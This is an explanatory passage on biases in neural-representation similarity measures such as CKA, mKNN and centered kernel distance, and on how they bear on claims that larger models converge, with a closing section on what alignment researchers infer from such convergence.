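Linear CKA should be near 0 for unrelated systems and 1 for matching ones. In the four-photograph example, it was 0.95 for the network and the brain area. If we shuffle the photographs in one system, so that the network's response to the dog may be paired with the brain area's response to the truck, CKA still averages 0.40 over the 24 possible orders. Wider layers and fewer inputs tend to raise this average, so two large models can score higher than two small ones even if they are no more alike.

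### Why unrelated representations score above zero

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables that CKA compares. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of a centred response with itself, which can't be negative. Shuffling one system's inputs moves the rows and columns of its table together, so the diagonal entries stay on the diagonal. Both tables therefore still have positive numbers in the same places, which raises the CKA score.

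We can calculate the average score exactly. Let K and L be the centred tables for *n* inputs, and let tr K be the sum of K's diagonal entries. Centring makes every row add up to zero, so the off-diagonal entries of K add up to −tr K. After a random shuffle of L, the entry at any diagonal position averages tr L / *n*, and the entry at any other position averages −tr L / (*n*(*n* − 1)). Multiplying these averages by the entries of K and adding up gives

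(tr K × tr L) / *n* + (tr K × tr L) / (*n*(*n* − 1)) = (tr K × tr L) / (*n* − 1).

CKA divides this by ‖K‖ × ‖L‖. The effective dimension, or participation ratio, of a representation is PR = (tr K)² / ‖K‖². It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and 50 if the variance is spread evenly over 50 directions. The random-pairing baseline is therefore

average CKA = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (*n* − 1).

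Shi and colleagues prove this for any two representations. Statisticians already knew it for the RV coefficient, the older name for linear CKA. In the photograph example, the effective dimensions are 1.34 for the network and 1.08 for the brain area, and *n* − 1 is 3. These values give 0.40.

To see the effect of width, suppose a layer has *d* units whose activations are independent Gaussian random numbers with variance 1. Each diagonal entry is about *d*, so the *n* diagonal entries contribute about *nd*² to ‖K‖². The off-diagonal entries average close to zero but have a typical size of √*d*, and there are about *n*² of them, so they contribute about *n*²*d*. Then tr K is about *nd*, ‖K‖² is about *nd*(*n* + *d*), and

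PR ≈ *nd* / (*n* + *d*).

For two such layers of equal width, the baseline is about *d* / (*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.11 for 128 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. With 4,096 units, a diagonal entry is about 4,096 and a typical off-diagonal entry about 64, so both tables look much the same whatever the layers represent. Lowering the baseline to 0.05 at that width would take about 78,000 inputs.

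Trained layers rarely spread their variance so evenly. If two 4,096-unit layers each have an effective dimension of 20, their baseline with 1,024 inputs is only 0.02. Widening a layer raises the baseline only if the extra units add directions with substantial variance. When one dimension dominates the variance of a language-model layer, the baseline is close to zero, but the score reflects little besides that dimension.

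### How the baseline differs between measures

This table gives the average score for unrelated Gaussian layers with 1,024 inputs.

| Width of both layers | Linear CKA | Mean squared CCA | mKNN, with k = 10 | RDM correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

CCA weights every direction equally, so its effective dimension is the full width *d*, and its baseline is *d* / (*n* − 1), capped at 1. Linear regression has the same baseline if the analyst fits and tests it on the same inputs.

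For nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10, each input has ten nearest neighbours in the first system. After shuffling, each of those ten has a 10-in-1,023 chance of being among the input's ten nearest in the second system. The baseline is therefore k / (*n* − 1), or 0.0098, whatever the width or effective dimension. With k = 100 it would be 0.098, so mKNN scores computed with different values of k or *n* have different baselines.

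The RDM correlation leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance, so its average over all shuffles is exactly zero. In simulations, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*) found that RSA scores for independent representations stay near zero at every width, while Procrustes similarity rises with width, as CKA does. A single shuffle can still score high by chance, as the shuffled photographs showed.

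### Width also inflates the scores of similar systems

The problem also affects related systems. Gröger and colleagues analyse two systems in which each unit adds a shared random signal to private noise, so that matching units have correlation ρ. Linear CKA would be ρ² at any width if the number of inputs were unlimited. They prove that when the number of inputs is fixed, it approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the shared signal.

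The previous calculation shows how fast this happens. The diagonal still contributes about *nd*² to the agreement, and the shared signal adds about *n*²*d*ρ² from the other entries, so

CKA ≈ (*d* + *n*ρ²) / (*d* + *n*).

If *b* is the baseline *d* / (*n* + *d*), this equals *b* + (1 − *b*)ρ². The next table again uses 1,024 inputs.

| Width | CKA if the true value is 0 | CKA if the true value is 0.25 | CKA if the true value is 0.5 |
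|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Greater width raises all the scores and shrinks the differences between them. A difference of 0.25 in true similarity appears as 0.22 at 128 units but only 0.05 at 4,096. An analyst who compares a narrow pair scoring 0.56 with a wide pair scoring 0.85 would conclude that the wide pair is more similar, when the narrow pair is.

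### Removing the bias from limited inputs

One correction leaves out every term in which an input meets itself. Setting the diagonals of the two tables to zero isn't quite enough, because the centring step also mixes each input with itself. Song and colleagues worked out the full correction in 2007. Take the uncentred tables of inner products, set their diagonals to zero, and let r_i and s_i be the sums of row i in K and L. Then

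S(K, L) = [the sum of K_ij × L_ij + (the sum of K × the sum of L) / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 × (the sum of r_i × s_i) / (*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3)),

and debiased CKA is S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) × S(L, L)). Kornblith and colleagues added this version in an update to their paper. Its average over random pairings is exactly zero, and Shi and colleagues prove that its typical size under random pairing is √(2 / (*n*(*n* − 3))). That is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, at any width. Like a cross-validated distance, it can be slightly negative.

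Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested debiased CKA because published comparisons with brains still used ordinary CKA. They first compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 units. Ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, according to the baseline formula, but debiased CKA stayed at zero.

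They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with human brain recordings. The recordings were fMRI for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, for 1,854 images. For each network layer, they computed CKA with the real recordings, with the same recordings after shuffling the images, and with random numbers. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers of both networks for both the real and the shuffled recordings. For fMRI, the scores were only slightly higher with the real recordings than with the shuffled ones, and for MEG they were no higher.

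The baseline formula accounts for this pattern. Shuffling leaves the effective dimension of the recordings unchanged, so ordinary CKA can rise and fall with the effective dimension of the network's layers, even if the recordings are unrelated to the images. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled and random data, slightly positive for real fMRI, and close to zero for real MEG. The MEG result shows that a layer-by-layer rise in ordinary CKA is not evidence that the brain's response is related to the networks'. The two could still be related, because the result covers only 39 sensors at the back of the head between 100 and 150 milliseconds after each image appeared.

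### Recordings that sample only some of the neurons

Debiased CKA has a bias of its own when an experimenter records only some of a brain area's neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then comes out too low. The numerator compares neurons in one system with neurons in the other. The denominator compares each system with itself, so every neuron also meets itself, which adds a positive amount. If the experimenter samples Q_A and Q_B neurons from populations with effective dimensions γ_A and γ_B, the average score is approximately

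the true CKA / √((1 + (γ_A − 1) / Q_A) × (1 + (γ_B − 1) / Q_B)).

For example, suppose every neuron in two populations responds to a random weighted sum of the same 300 independent inputs. The complete populations have identical geometry, so the true CKA is 1. With 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA is only 0.40. Showing more images doesn't bring the score closer to 1, because the number of images isn't in the formula.

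Chun and colleagues apply the same principle here by leaving out the terms in which a neuron is paired with itself. They tested this on recordings from about 1,000 electrodes in each of two monkeys, across the visual areas V1, V4 and IT. They split the electrodes in one area of one animal into two sets, which should have a CKA of 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA scored well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new version came close to 1 even with very few. In comparisons with image networks, the older versions were nearly right for V1 but much too low for V4 and IT. An analyst using them might conclude that networks are worse models of the later areas simply because those areas need more electrodes.

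Murphy and colleagues conclude from their random tables that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of units. Chun and colleagues point out that this is true only when the systems are unrelated. The formula multiplies the true CKA by a factor that depends on the number of neurons, so the factor has no effect when the true CKA is zero.

Whether to use the second correction for an artificial network depends on the question. An analyst usually has all of a layer's units, so debiased CKA correctly measures how similar two particular layers are without it. But if the question is whether two training procedures lead to the same geometry, regardless of which units a network of limited width happens to form, it makes more sense to treat the units as a sample and apply the second correction.

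### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Debiasing requires a new derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline directly instead, by shuffling one system's inputs many times and recomputing the score. They pool the true score with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take a high percentile as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, τ is the 191st lowest of 201 scores. If s is the true score and s_max is the highest possible one, the calibrated score is

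(s − τ) / (s_max − τ), or 0 if that is negative.

This reverses the squeezing described above. In the model with a shared signal, τ is close to *b* when there are many inputs. Subtracting *b* from *b* + (1 − *b*)ρ² and dividing by 1 − *b* gives ρ². The scores of 0.33 at 128 units, 0.63 at 1,024 and 0.85 at 4,096 all become about 0.25.

In simulations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units, unrelated representations got a positive calibrated score at most 5% of the time, and calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. The method also worked for activations with many extreme values. Subtracting the average shuffled score gave similar results, but dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores could distort the results because those scores often have a lopsided distribution. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. An analyst who reports the best match among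 many layers also has to repeat that search for each shuffle, as the next section explains.

A calibrated score depends on both the strength of a relation and the evidence for it. Of the 24 orders of the four photographs, four give the true CKA of 0.947 and four more give 0.945, so the threshold τ is also 0.947 and the calibrated score is 0. The network and the brain area may still be related, but four photographs are too few to rule out that they are unrelated. With thousands of inputs, τ is close to the average shuffled score, and the calibrated score mostly reflects strength.

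The method also assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two systems were unrelated, every pairing of their inputs would be equally likely. This fails when the inputs come in groups. Suppose an analyst uses 64 almost identical frames from each of 16 videos, or 1,024 frames in total. Two systems that place the videos at equal distances from one another have a CKA of 1, even though all they share is that they group frames by video. Their effective dimension is 15, so shuffling individual frames gives a baseline of 15/1,023, or about 0.015, and the calibrated score is still 1. Shuffling whole videos leaves CKA at 1 every time, so the score is no evidence that the systems agree on which videos are alike. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that either move whole groups or shuffle only within them.

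Even with suitable shuffles, a calibrated score above zero shows only that the systems are related in some way. Cui and colleagues' random networks had a CKA of 0.99 because both preserved the similarities between the images' pixels. Calibration wouldn't remove this agreement, because shuffling the images would destroy it. Gröger and colleagues got calibrated scores of zero from unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, and they conclude that sharing inputs produces inflation rather than real convergence. That can't be true of all random networks, because Chun and colleagues' example also uses random weights on shared inputs, and its complete populations have a CKA of 1. A sufficiently wide random layer preserves the geometry of its inputs, and whether that counts as similarity depends on what the analyst wants to know.

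### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Even Chun and colleagues' corrected CKA is slightly biased, because it divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved that no estimator can completely remove the bias for either CKA or squared Procrustes distance.

Their proof uses two simple populations. Every neuron in the first has the same pattern of responses across inputs. Each neuron in the second has that pattern with probability *p*, and otherwise has an unrelated pattern of the same strength. With all the neurons and inputs, the measures would be

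CKA = *p* / √(2*p*² − 2*p* + 1),

squared Procrustes distance = 2 − 2√*p*.

An experimenter samples N neurons from the second population and counts those with the first pattern. The probability of each count is a polynomial in *p*, so the average value of any estimator is too. Neither formula above is a polynomial, so no estimator can be right on average for every *p*.

Xiong and colleagues therefore study the squared centered kernel distance, which does have an unbiased estimator. This distance is the average squared difference between matching entries in the two systems' tables of inner products, after each table has been divided by its system's number of units and centred. For the two populations in the proof, it equals 2(1 − *p*)², a polynomial in *p*. The estimator leaves out the terms in which an input or a neuron is paired with itself. It stays unbiased if the neurons' noise is independent,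 but requires two presentations of each input if the noise is correlated.

They also prove a limit on its random error. If M is the number of inputs, N_X and N_Y are the numbers of neurons, and ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y, the variance of the estimate is at most

C × (the squared distance × ε + ε²),

where C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. The dimension of the input space does not affect the rate at which the error shrinks. Learning how one neuron responds to every possible image becomes far harder as images vary in more ways, but estimating this distance does not. The formula also implies that adding only images or only neurons soon stops helping. With 100 neurons in each system, going from 100 images to 10,000 reduces ε only from 0.030 to 0.020. Tests on random networks, trained image networks and monkey recordings agreed with this, and Xiong and colleagues advise keeping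 the numbers of images and neurons roughly equal.

They criticise methods that estimate a zero point from the data, such as that of Gröger and colleagues. They accept that these methods have corrected overconfident claims, but object that the methods don't account for biased sampling of inputs or neurons. The objection is fair for brain recordings. Calibrated CKA closely follows debiased CKA, so it should also be biased downward when there are few neurons, and a correct zero point doesn't make the rest of the scale correct. The objection matters less when the analyst has every unit of two networks and only wants to know whether the networks are related.

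The new distance doesn't remove the need for a baseline when comparing models of different sizes either. It is zero for identical systems but has no fixed value for unrelated ones. If two unrelated systems are each scaled to a total variance of 1, their squared distance is 1/PR_A + 1/PR_B, where PR is a system's effective dimension. That is 0.2 when both have an effective dimension of 10, but 0.002 when both have 1,000. Unrelated high-dimensional systems therefore appear similar even with unlimited data. Without such scaling, doubling one system's activations changes the distance, which Xiong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They chose the distance because its errors can be analysed, and don't recommend it over other measures in general.

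### What changes as networks get wider

Some of the rise in similarity with size is real. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and found that CKA between networks of the same width approached 1 as they got wider, with early layers approaching it first. The random-pairing baseline can't explain much of this, because the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and at that sample size two layers with an effective dimension of 100 have a baseline of only 0.01.

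Another explanation is that a wider layer samples the same underlying geometry more thoroughly. If a layer's units were independent draws from a population with an effective dimension of 300, the formula from Chun and colleagues would give a debiased CKA between two such layers of 0.40 with 200 units, 0.87 with 2,000 and 0.985 with 20,000. The wider layers would indeed be more alike, but only because chance differences between their units average out, not because training taught the wide networks anything it didn't teach the narrow ones.

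One of Kornblith and colleagues' results suggests that sampling and the random-pairing baseline don't fully explain the effect of width on CKA. By the same formula, a layer with 200 units should have a CKA of about 0.63 with an extremely wide layer, but only 0.40 with another layer of 200 units. The baseline would also favour the wider partner. In the experiments, however, networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. Narrow networks therefore seem to share something that wide ones lack.

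Vyas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They studied networks in the feature-learning regime, where training substantially changes the internal representations however wide the network is. On CIFAR-5m, networks of realistic widths had the same losses throughout training and made the same predictions on individual test images. Their internal representations were consistent across large widths. On harder tasks, including ImageNet and language modelling, differences between widths grew during training.

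Vyas and colleagues separate two causes of these differences. The first is that a network's output varies with its random starting values, and the variance is inversely proportional to width. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes this variation. The second is a systematic disadvantage of narrow networks, since an average of several narrow networks still performed worse than a single wide one. The first cause resembles the sampling effect, and the second fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that narrow networks resemble each other more than they resemble the widest.

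Size can also make networks look less alike. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used CKA to compare all the layers of a network with each other. In small networks, layers grew gradually less similar the further apart they were. Many very wide or very deep networks had a long run of layers that were nearly identical by CKA, which Nguyen and colleagues call block structure. Across networks that differed only in their random seeds, layers outside the block were fairly similar, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. Large networks without a block matched each other at corresponding depths.

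Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith later traced the block to a few dominant inputs whose activations are much larger than the rest, and which differ from seed to seed. The extreme case of a single dominant input explains both patterns. The centred table then describes little more than the contrast between that input and all the others. Two layers with the same dominant input have a CKA close to 1. If the dominant inputs differ, CKA is 1/(*n* − 1)², or about one in a million with 1,000 inputs, even if the layers represent all the remaining inputs in the same way. Davari and colleagues exploited the same sensitivity by moving a single response far away from the others.

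When one input dominates a layer's responses, neither debiasing nor calibration would reveal the agreement on the other inputs. The layer's effective dimension is close to 1, so there is hardly any baseline to subtract. The analyst has to look for unusually large responses and recompute the score without the inputs that produce them.

Later work helps to separate these effects. Gröger and colleagues compared image networks within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, whose members share their training data and objective but differ in width. They used 1,024 images throughout, and the threshold from shuffling rose with the combined width of the two networks (correlation 0.88). This confirms that raw CKA scores from pretrained models of different widths have different zero points, although it doesn't measure how much their real similarity changes. Nielsen and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing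 a layer of fixed size in networks of different widths.

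## Layer search and the claim that models converge as they grow

The best-known claim that networks become more alike as they grow comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a model that learned enough from either would arrive at the same representation.

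Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to converge as they grow. Each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain possible as tasks are added. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to get close to it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to strengthen with size, which would keep large networks from learning needlessly complicated representations of their own.

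The arguments from tasks and size concern what a network can compute from its representation. They don't determine the distances within that representation, because reparametrizing the network can change the distances without changing what it computes. A preference for simplicity could determine the distances too if it takes a form like weight decay, which made separately trained linear autoencoders agree.

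### A world in which convergence is exact

Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world consisting of a sequence of events, each with exactly one picture and one sentence. A contrastive learner receives pairs of pictures and has to distinguish pairs whose events happened close together in time from pairs of pictures from random moments.

Let P(a) and P(b) be how often events a and b occur, and P(a, b) how often they occur close together. The evidence that a pair is real is the ratio of P(a, b) to P(a) × P(b), the rate expected from random pairing. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information:

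PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose dogs, leashes and pianos each make up 10% of events. If 5% of the real pairs are a dog and a leash, their PMI is log(0.05/0.01), or 1.6. If only 0.1% are a dog and a piano, their PMI is −2.3. The learner scores each pair by the inner product of its two representations, so with enough data and a suitable world, training makes each inner product equal to that pair's PMI plus a constant c.

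A second learner that receives only sentences ends up with the same values, because the sentences occur together exactly as often as the pictures do. Its constant may differ, but the constant cancels out of every squared distance, so its RDM is identical to that of the learner that saw only pictures.

Real pictures and captions do not correspond one to one. The caption "a dog in a park" fits countless photographs, and Huh and colleagues mention that it is hard to see how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that the amount of information shared by two kinds of data limits how similar their representations can become. In a preliminary test, they gave language models captions of different lengths for the same images, and the models matched vision models better when the captions were more detailed.

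The result also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues, discussed in an earlier section, proved that even in an idealised world like this one, two contrastive objectives can produce distances in the same order but with different values. The learners also recover only how often things occur together in their data. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the mathematics and the observed convergence, but objects that a co-occurrence statistic does not support the Platonic interpretation.

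### The test on images and captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the networks by how many of 19 classification tasks each could do well, and found that networks in the more capable groups shared more nearest neighbours with each other. Dozens of the networks were small and trained on different image sets, some of them synthetic. If these were mostly the weak networks, their unusual training data could explain their differences from each other as much as their lack of ability could.

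The better-known test compares vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. They averaged the language models' activations over all the tokens in a caption, capped the activations at the 95th percentile and scaled each activation vector to length 1. They then computed mKNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept only the highest score because they did not know in advance which layers would match.

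Language models that predicted web text better had higher similarity scores with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Language models that matched a vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP, which had learned from captions, had the highest scores, but its scores fell after further training on image labels.

Apart from these CLIP scores, the similarity reached about 0.16, so an image and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. That is about sixteen times the 0.0098 expected for unrelated models, but far from the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

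They also report that CKA showed only a very weak trend in their first attempts, even between models of the same kind, and that using just the last token of a caption gave no strong signal. They defend mKNN by arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable, but a trend is less convincing when researchers have tried other measures and settled on one that shows it. The trend may also have levelled off. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, report that the rise with language-model strength saturates for recent models, and that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger datasets.

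### Why the best of many scores is too high

Choosing the best match from all pairs of layers gives deeper models an advantage. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Even if the models are unrelated, some pairs will score above average by chance, and the highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs.

Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on this effect. Suppose that for unrelated models every pair of layers has the same average score μ, and the probability of exceeding it by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ describes the size of chance fluctuations. With M pairs, the probability that at least one exceeds μ by t is at most M times as large. This stops being a small number when t falls to about σ√(2 log M), so the expected maximum is at most

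μ + Cσ√(log M),

for some constant C. The pairs do not have to be independent. Neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, which makes the effective number of comparisons smaller than M.

When an analyst searches all pairs of layers for the highest similarity score, the calibration has to include the search. If each pair were calibrated separately at a 5% significance level, about seven of the 144 pairs from two unrelated 12-layer models would exceed their own thresholds on average, and the search would pick one of them. For each shuffle, the analyst instead puts one model's inputs in the same new order in all its layers, repeats the whole search and keeps the highest score. These highest scores set the threshold, just as the shuffled scores do for a single pair of layers.

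Using the same shuffled order in every layer preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so each shuffled search has the same effective number of comparisons as the real one. Gröger and colleagues tested the method on pairs of artificial "models" whose layers were independent random numbers. The highest CKA rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128, even when they calibrated each pair of layers separately. The rise disappeared when they repeated the search within each shuffle.

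In pretrained models, the number of layers seems to matter very little. √(2 log M) is 3.2 for 144 layer pairs and 3.9 for 2,304, so quadrupling both models' depths raises the limit by less than one σ. With 1,024 inputs, chance fluctuations in CKA are around 0.001. Shi and colleagues measured the effect directly in 136 pairs of vision and language models. After shuffling, the highest CKA across layer pairs was on average only 0.00006 above the CKA of the single layer pair with the highest random-pairing baseline.

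That baseline varies much more because effective dimension can differ greatly between layers. A single layer with a high baseline can therefore set the threshold for the entire search. This doesn't happen with mKNN, because its baseline is the same for every pair of layers.

### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the cross-modal test with calibration, using the same 1,024 images and captions and 204 pairs of vision and language models. They ranked the language models by how well they predicted text, and correlated this ranking with the highest similarity score for each pair of models.

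| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend also disappeared for SVCCA, but it remained for two other measures based on nearest neighbours. CKA and mKNN differed in the same way when language models were compared with video models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, and that most of the evidence for convergence in their overall geometry came from the effects of width and depth on the similarity scores.

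Huh and colleagues relied on mKNN and found little trend with CKA, so the result removes less of their original evidence than it may seem to. A correlation of 0.45 also leaves a weak trend, but the trend is hard to estimate precisely because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models. The correlation combines models from several families, so it reflects differences between families as well as differences in size within them.

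### How calibrating a maximum can remove a real trend

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the calibration itself can remove or reverse a trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest baseline, which are not necessarily the layers that match best.

In this invented example, a small and a large language model each have one early and one late layer, and we compare each of these layers with the same layer of a vision model. The threshold for the maximum is approximately the higher of the two baselines.

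| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer, CKA | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Early layer, baseline | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Late layer, CKA | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Late layer, baseline | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Maximum after calibration | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Late layer calibrated alone | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The late layer gives the best match in both models, and its similarity to the vision model increases with size. But the early layer's baseline also increases, and the calibrated maximum falls. The calibration still limits how often unrelated models get a positive score, as Gröger and colleagues proved, but this does not make two positive scores comparable.

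Something similar happened in BLOOMZ, a family of language models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters. The best matches were mostly near the last layer, while the highest baselines were usually in the first two layers. From the smallest model to the largest, the average maximum CKA rose from 0.336 to 0.384. The threshold also rose, from 0.135 to 0.184, which cancelled the gain. But the threshold for the best-matching layers stayed between 0.107 and 0.121. When Shi and colleagues searched only the second half of each language model, the upward trend returned.

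They compared four language-model families with the 17 vision models that Gröger and colleagues had used. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest similarity score, then averaged these correlations over the vision models to get a trend. A trend of 1 means the score always rose with size, and −1 means it always fell.

| Family | Sizes | CKA before calibration | CKA after | Debiased CKA before | Debiased CKA after |
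|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Debiased CKA is a useful check because its baseline is zero in every layer. In BLOOMZ it rises clearly with size, which suggests that calibrating ordinary CKA hid a real trend. In LLaMA-1 it falls, so the rise in ordinary CKA was probably an artefact that calibration correctly removed.

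The LLaMA-1 result also shows that a mismatch between layers is not the whole explanation. The highest baselines and the best matches were both late in that network. From 7 to 30 billion parameters, the threshold rose by 0.033 and the maximum CKA by only 0.014. Searching only the second half of the network left the trend at −0.85. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the upward trend, but the trend was −0.88.

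Comparing fixed layers supports convergence more strongly than taking the maximum across layers. With the same preprocessing as Huh and colleagues, calibrated CKA rose with size in all four families at both the middle and last layers. In LLaMA-1, the trends were 0.97 and 1.00, respectively. A model's middle and last layers can therefore become more similar to a vision model's even when its best match across all layers does not improve. It is not obvious which comparison matters more for the broad claim that models converge. Taking the maximum allows for models that do similar processing at different depths, while using fixed layers avoids comparing a different part of the network at each size.

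These trends rest on very few models. Three sizes can occur in only six orders, so even a perfect trend in LLaMA-1 or OpenLLaMA has at least a one-in-six chance of arising at random. The models also differ in width and depth, and the largest LLaMA-1 model had more training data. Pythia is the best test of the four because its seven models were trained on the same data in the same order, and its CKA trend remained after calibration. Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop of at least 0.10 for Pythia and found a drop of only 0.03. Pythia's raw score grew by about 0.024 with each doubling in size, while the threshold grew by 0.006.

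The two groups also disagree when they use the same statistic. Shi and colleagues pooled 187 pairs of models and found that calibration lowered the correlation for CKA from 0.50 to 0.40 and left the one for mKNN at 0.51. After accounting for the choice of vision models, they could not conclude that the correlation fell more for CKA than for mKNN. Their collection did not include the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

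The results for debiased CKA are harder to reconcile. Gröger and colleagues found that its correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, while Shi and colleagues found a change from 0.37 to 0.36. Removing a baseline should hardly affect a score whose baseline is already zero. Neither the choice of layers nor the argument about width explains the fall from 0.65, and Shi and colleagues do not determine its cause.

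One of their secondary results supports Gröger and colleagues. When they varied the size of the vision model instead and used only the last layers, CKA showed no trend (−0.04) after they subtracted the average shuffled score, while mKNN showed a clear one (0.71). The contrast between the measures can therefore appear without a search over layers. Whether overall geometry converges with size is still unsettled, and the answer so far depends on which models grow and which layers researchers compare.

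### Trends that depend on preprocessing

All the CKA trends in the table come from activations capped at the 95th percentile, the step that Huh and colleagues took to limit very large values. Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with each response scaled to length 1 but without the cap. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, after subtraction of the average shuffled score, the trends reversed:

| Measure | Trend with the cap | Trend without the cap |
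|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| mKNN | 0.84 | −0.92 |

A trend of −1.00 means that CKA fell with every increase in size for all 17 vision models. Leaving out the cap also affected the search over layers. Before any calibration, it lowered the trend in the highest CKA from 0.68 to −0.50 in LLaMA-1, from 0.88 to −0.26 in OpenLLaMA, and from 0.93 to 0.68 in Pythia.

Without the cap, a few dimensions with very large values can dominate the distances in a language model, as Timkey and van Schijndel found. This probably explains why the average CKA at BLOOMZ's middle layer, after the subtraction, was between 0.113 and 0.130 with the cap and at most 0.014 without it. If so, the downward trend mostly reflects those few dimensions, and the upward trend mostly reflects the rest.

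Neither version is automatically correct, because the large dimensions affect the predictions of some models but not others. The reversal of the mKNN trend matters most for the original hypothesis. Calibration left that trend nearly unchanged in all four families, but it cannot correct for preprocessing, because the real and shuffled scores use the same preprocessing.

### What alignment researchers infer from convergence

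Some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, welcome convergence. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that many kinds of cognitive system will converge on them. The usual example is the temperature of a gas, which summarises the motion of a vast number of molecules. *Abstractions are not Natural* defines the hypothesis this way before arguing against it.

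If human concepts are natural in this sense, a capable model should contain concepts that people can recognise. Researchers could then look for a concept such as "apple" or "promise" inside a model without first deciphering an unfamiliar way of categorising the world. Methods for finding a concept in one model would also be more likely to work in others.

Whether models converge matters more when the concepts are moral. The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* says that models such as Claude Opus 3 lead some people to believe that training can find a general, and possibly natural, concept of good. If so, more capable systems could be expected to find it too, and letting them make important decisions would be safer. But if models share the concept only because their designs and data are similar, they might lose it if training changed.

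In 2026, several objections to these inferences appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares the convergence of models to that of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both have to swim fast. That shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but have a completely different body. Similar networks that learn from similar data may likewise converge without having found the only good way to describe the world.

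One commenter on the post replied that the pressures that matter are close to universal, because any intelligent system benefits from predicting well and using few resources. The commenter also doubted that the human concept of good is a natural abstraction. Both positions are compatible with systems converging on physical objects but disagreeing about values, the case that matters most for alignment.

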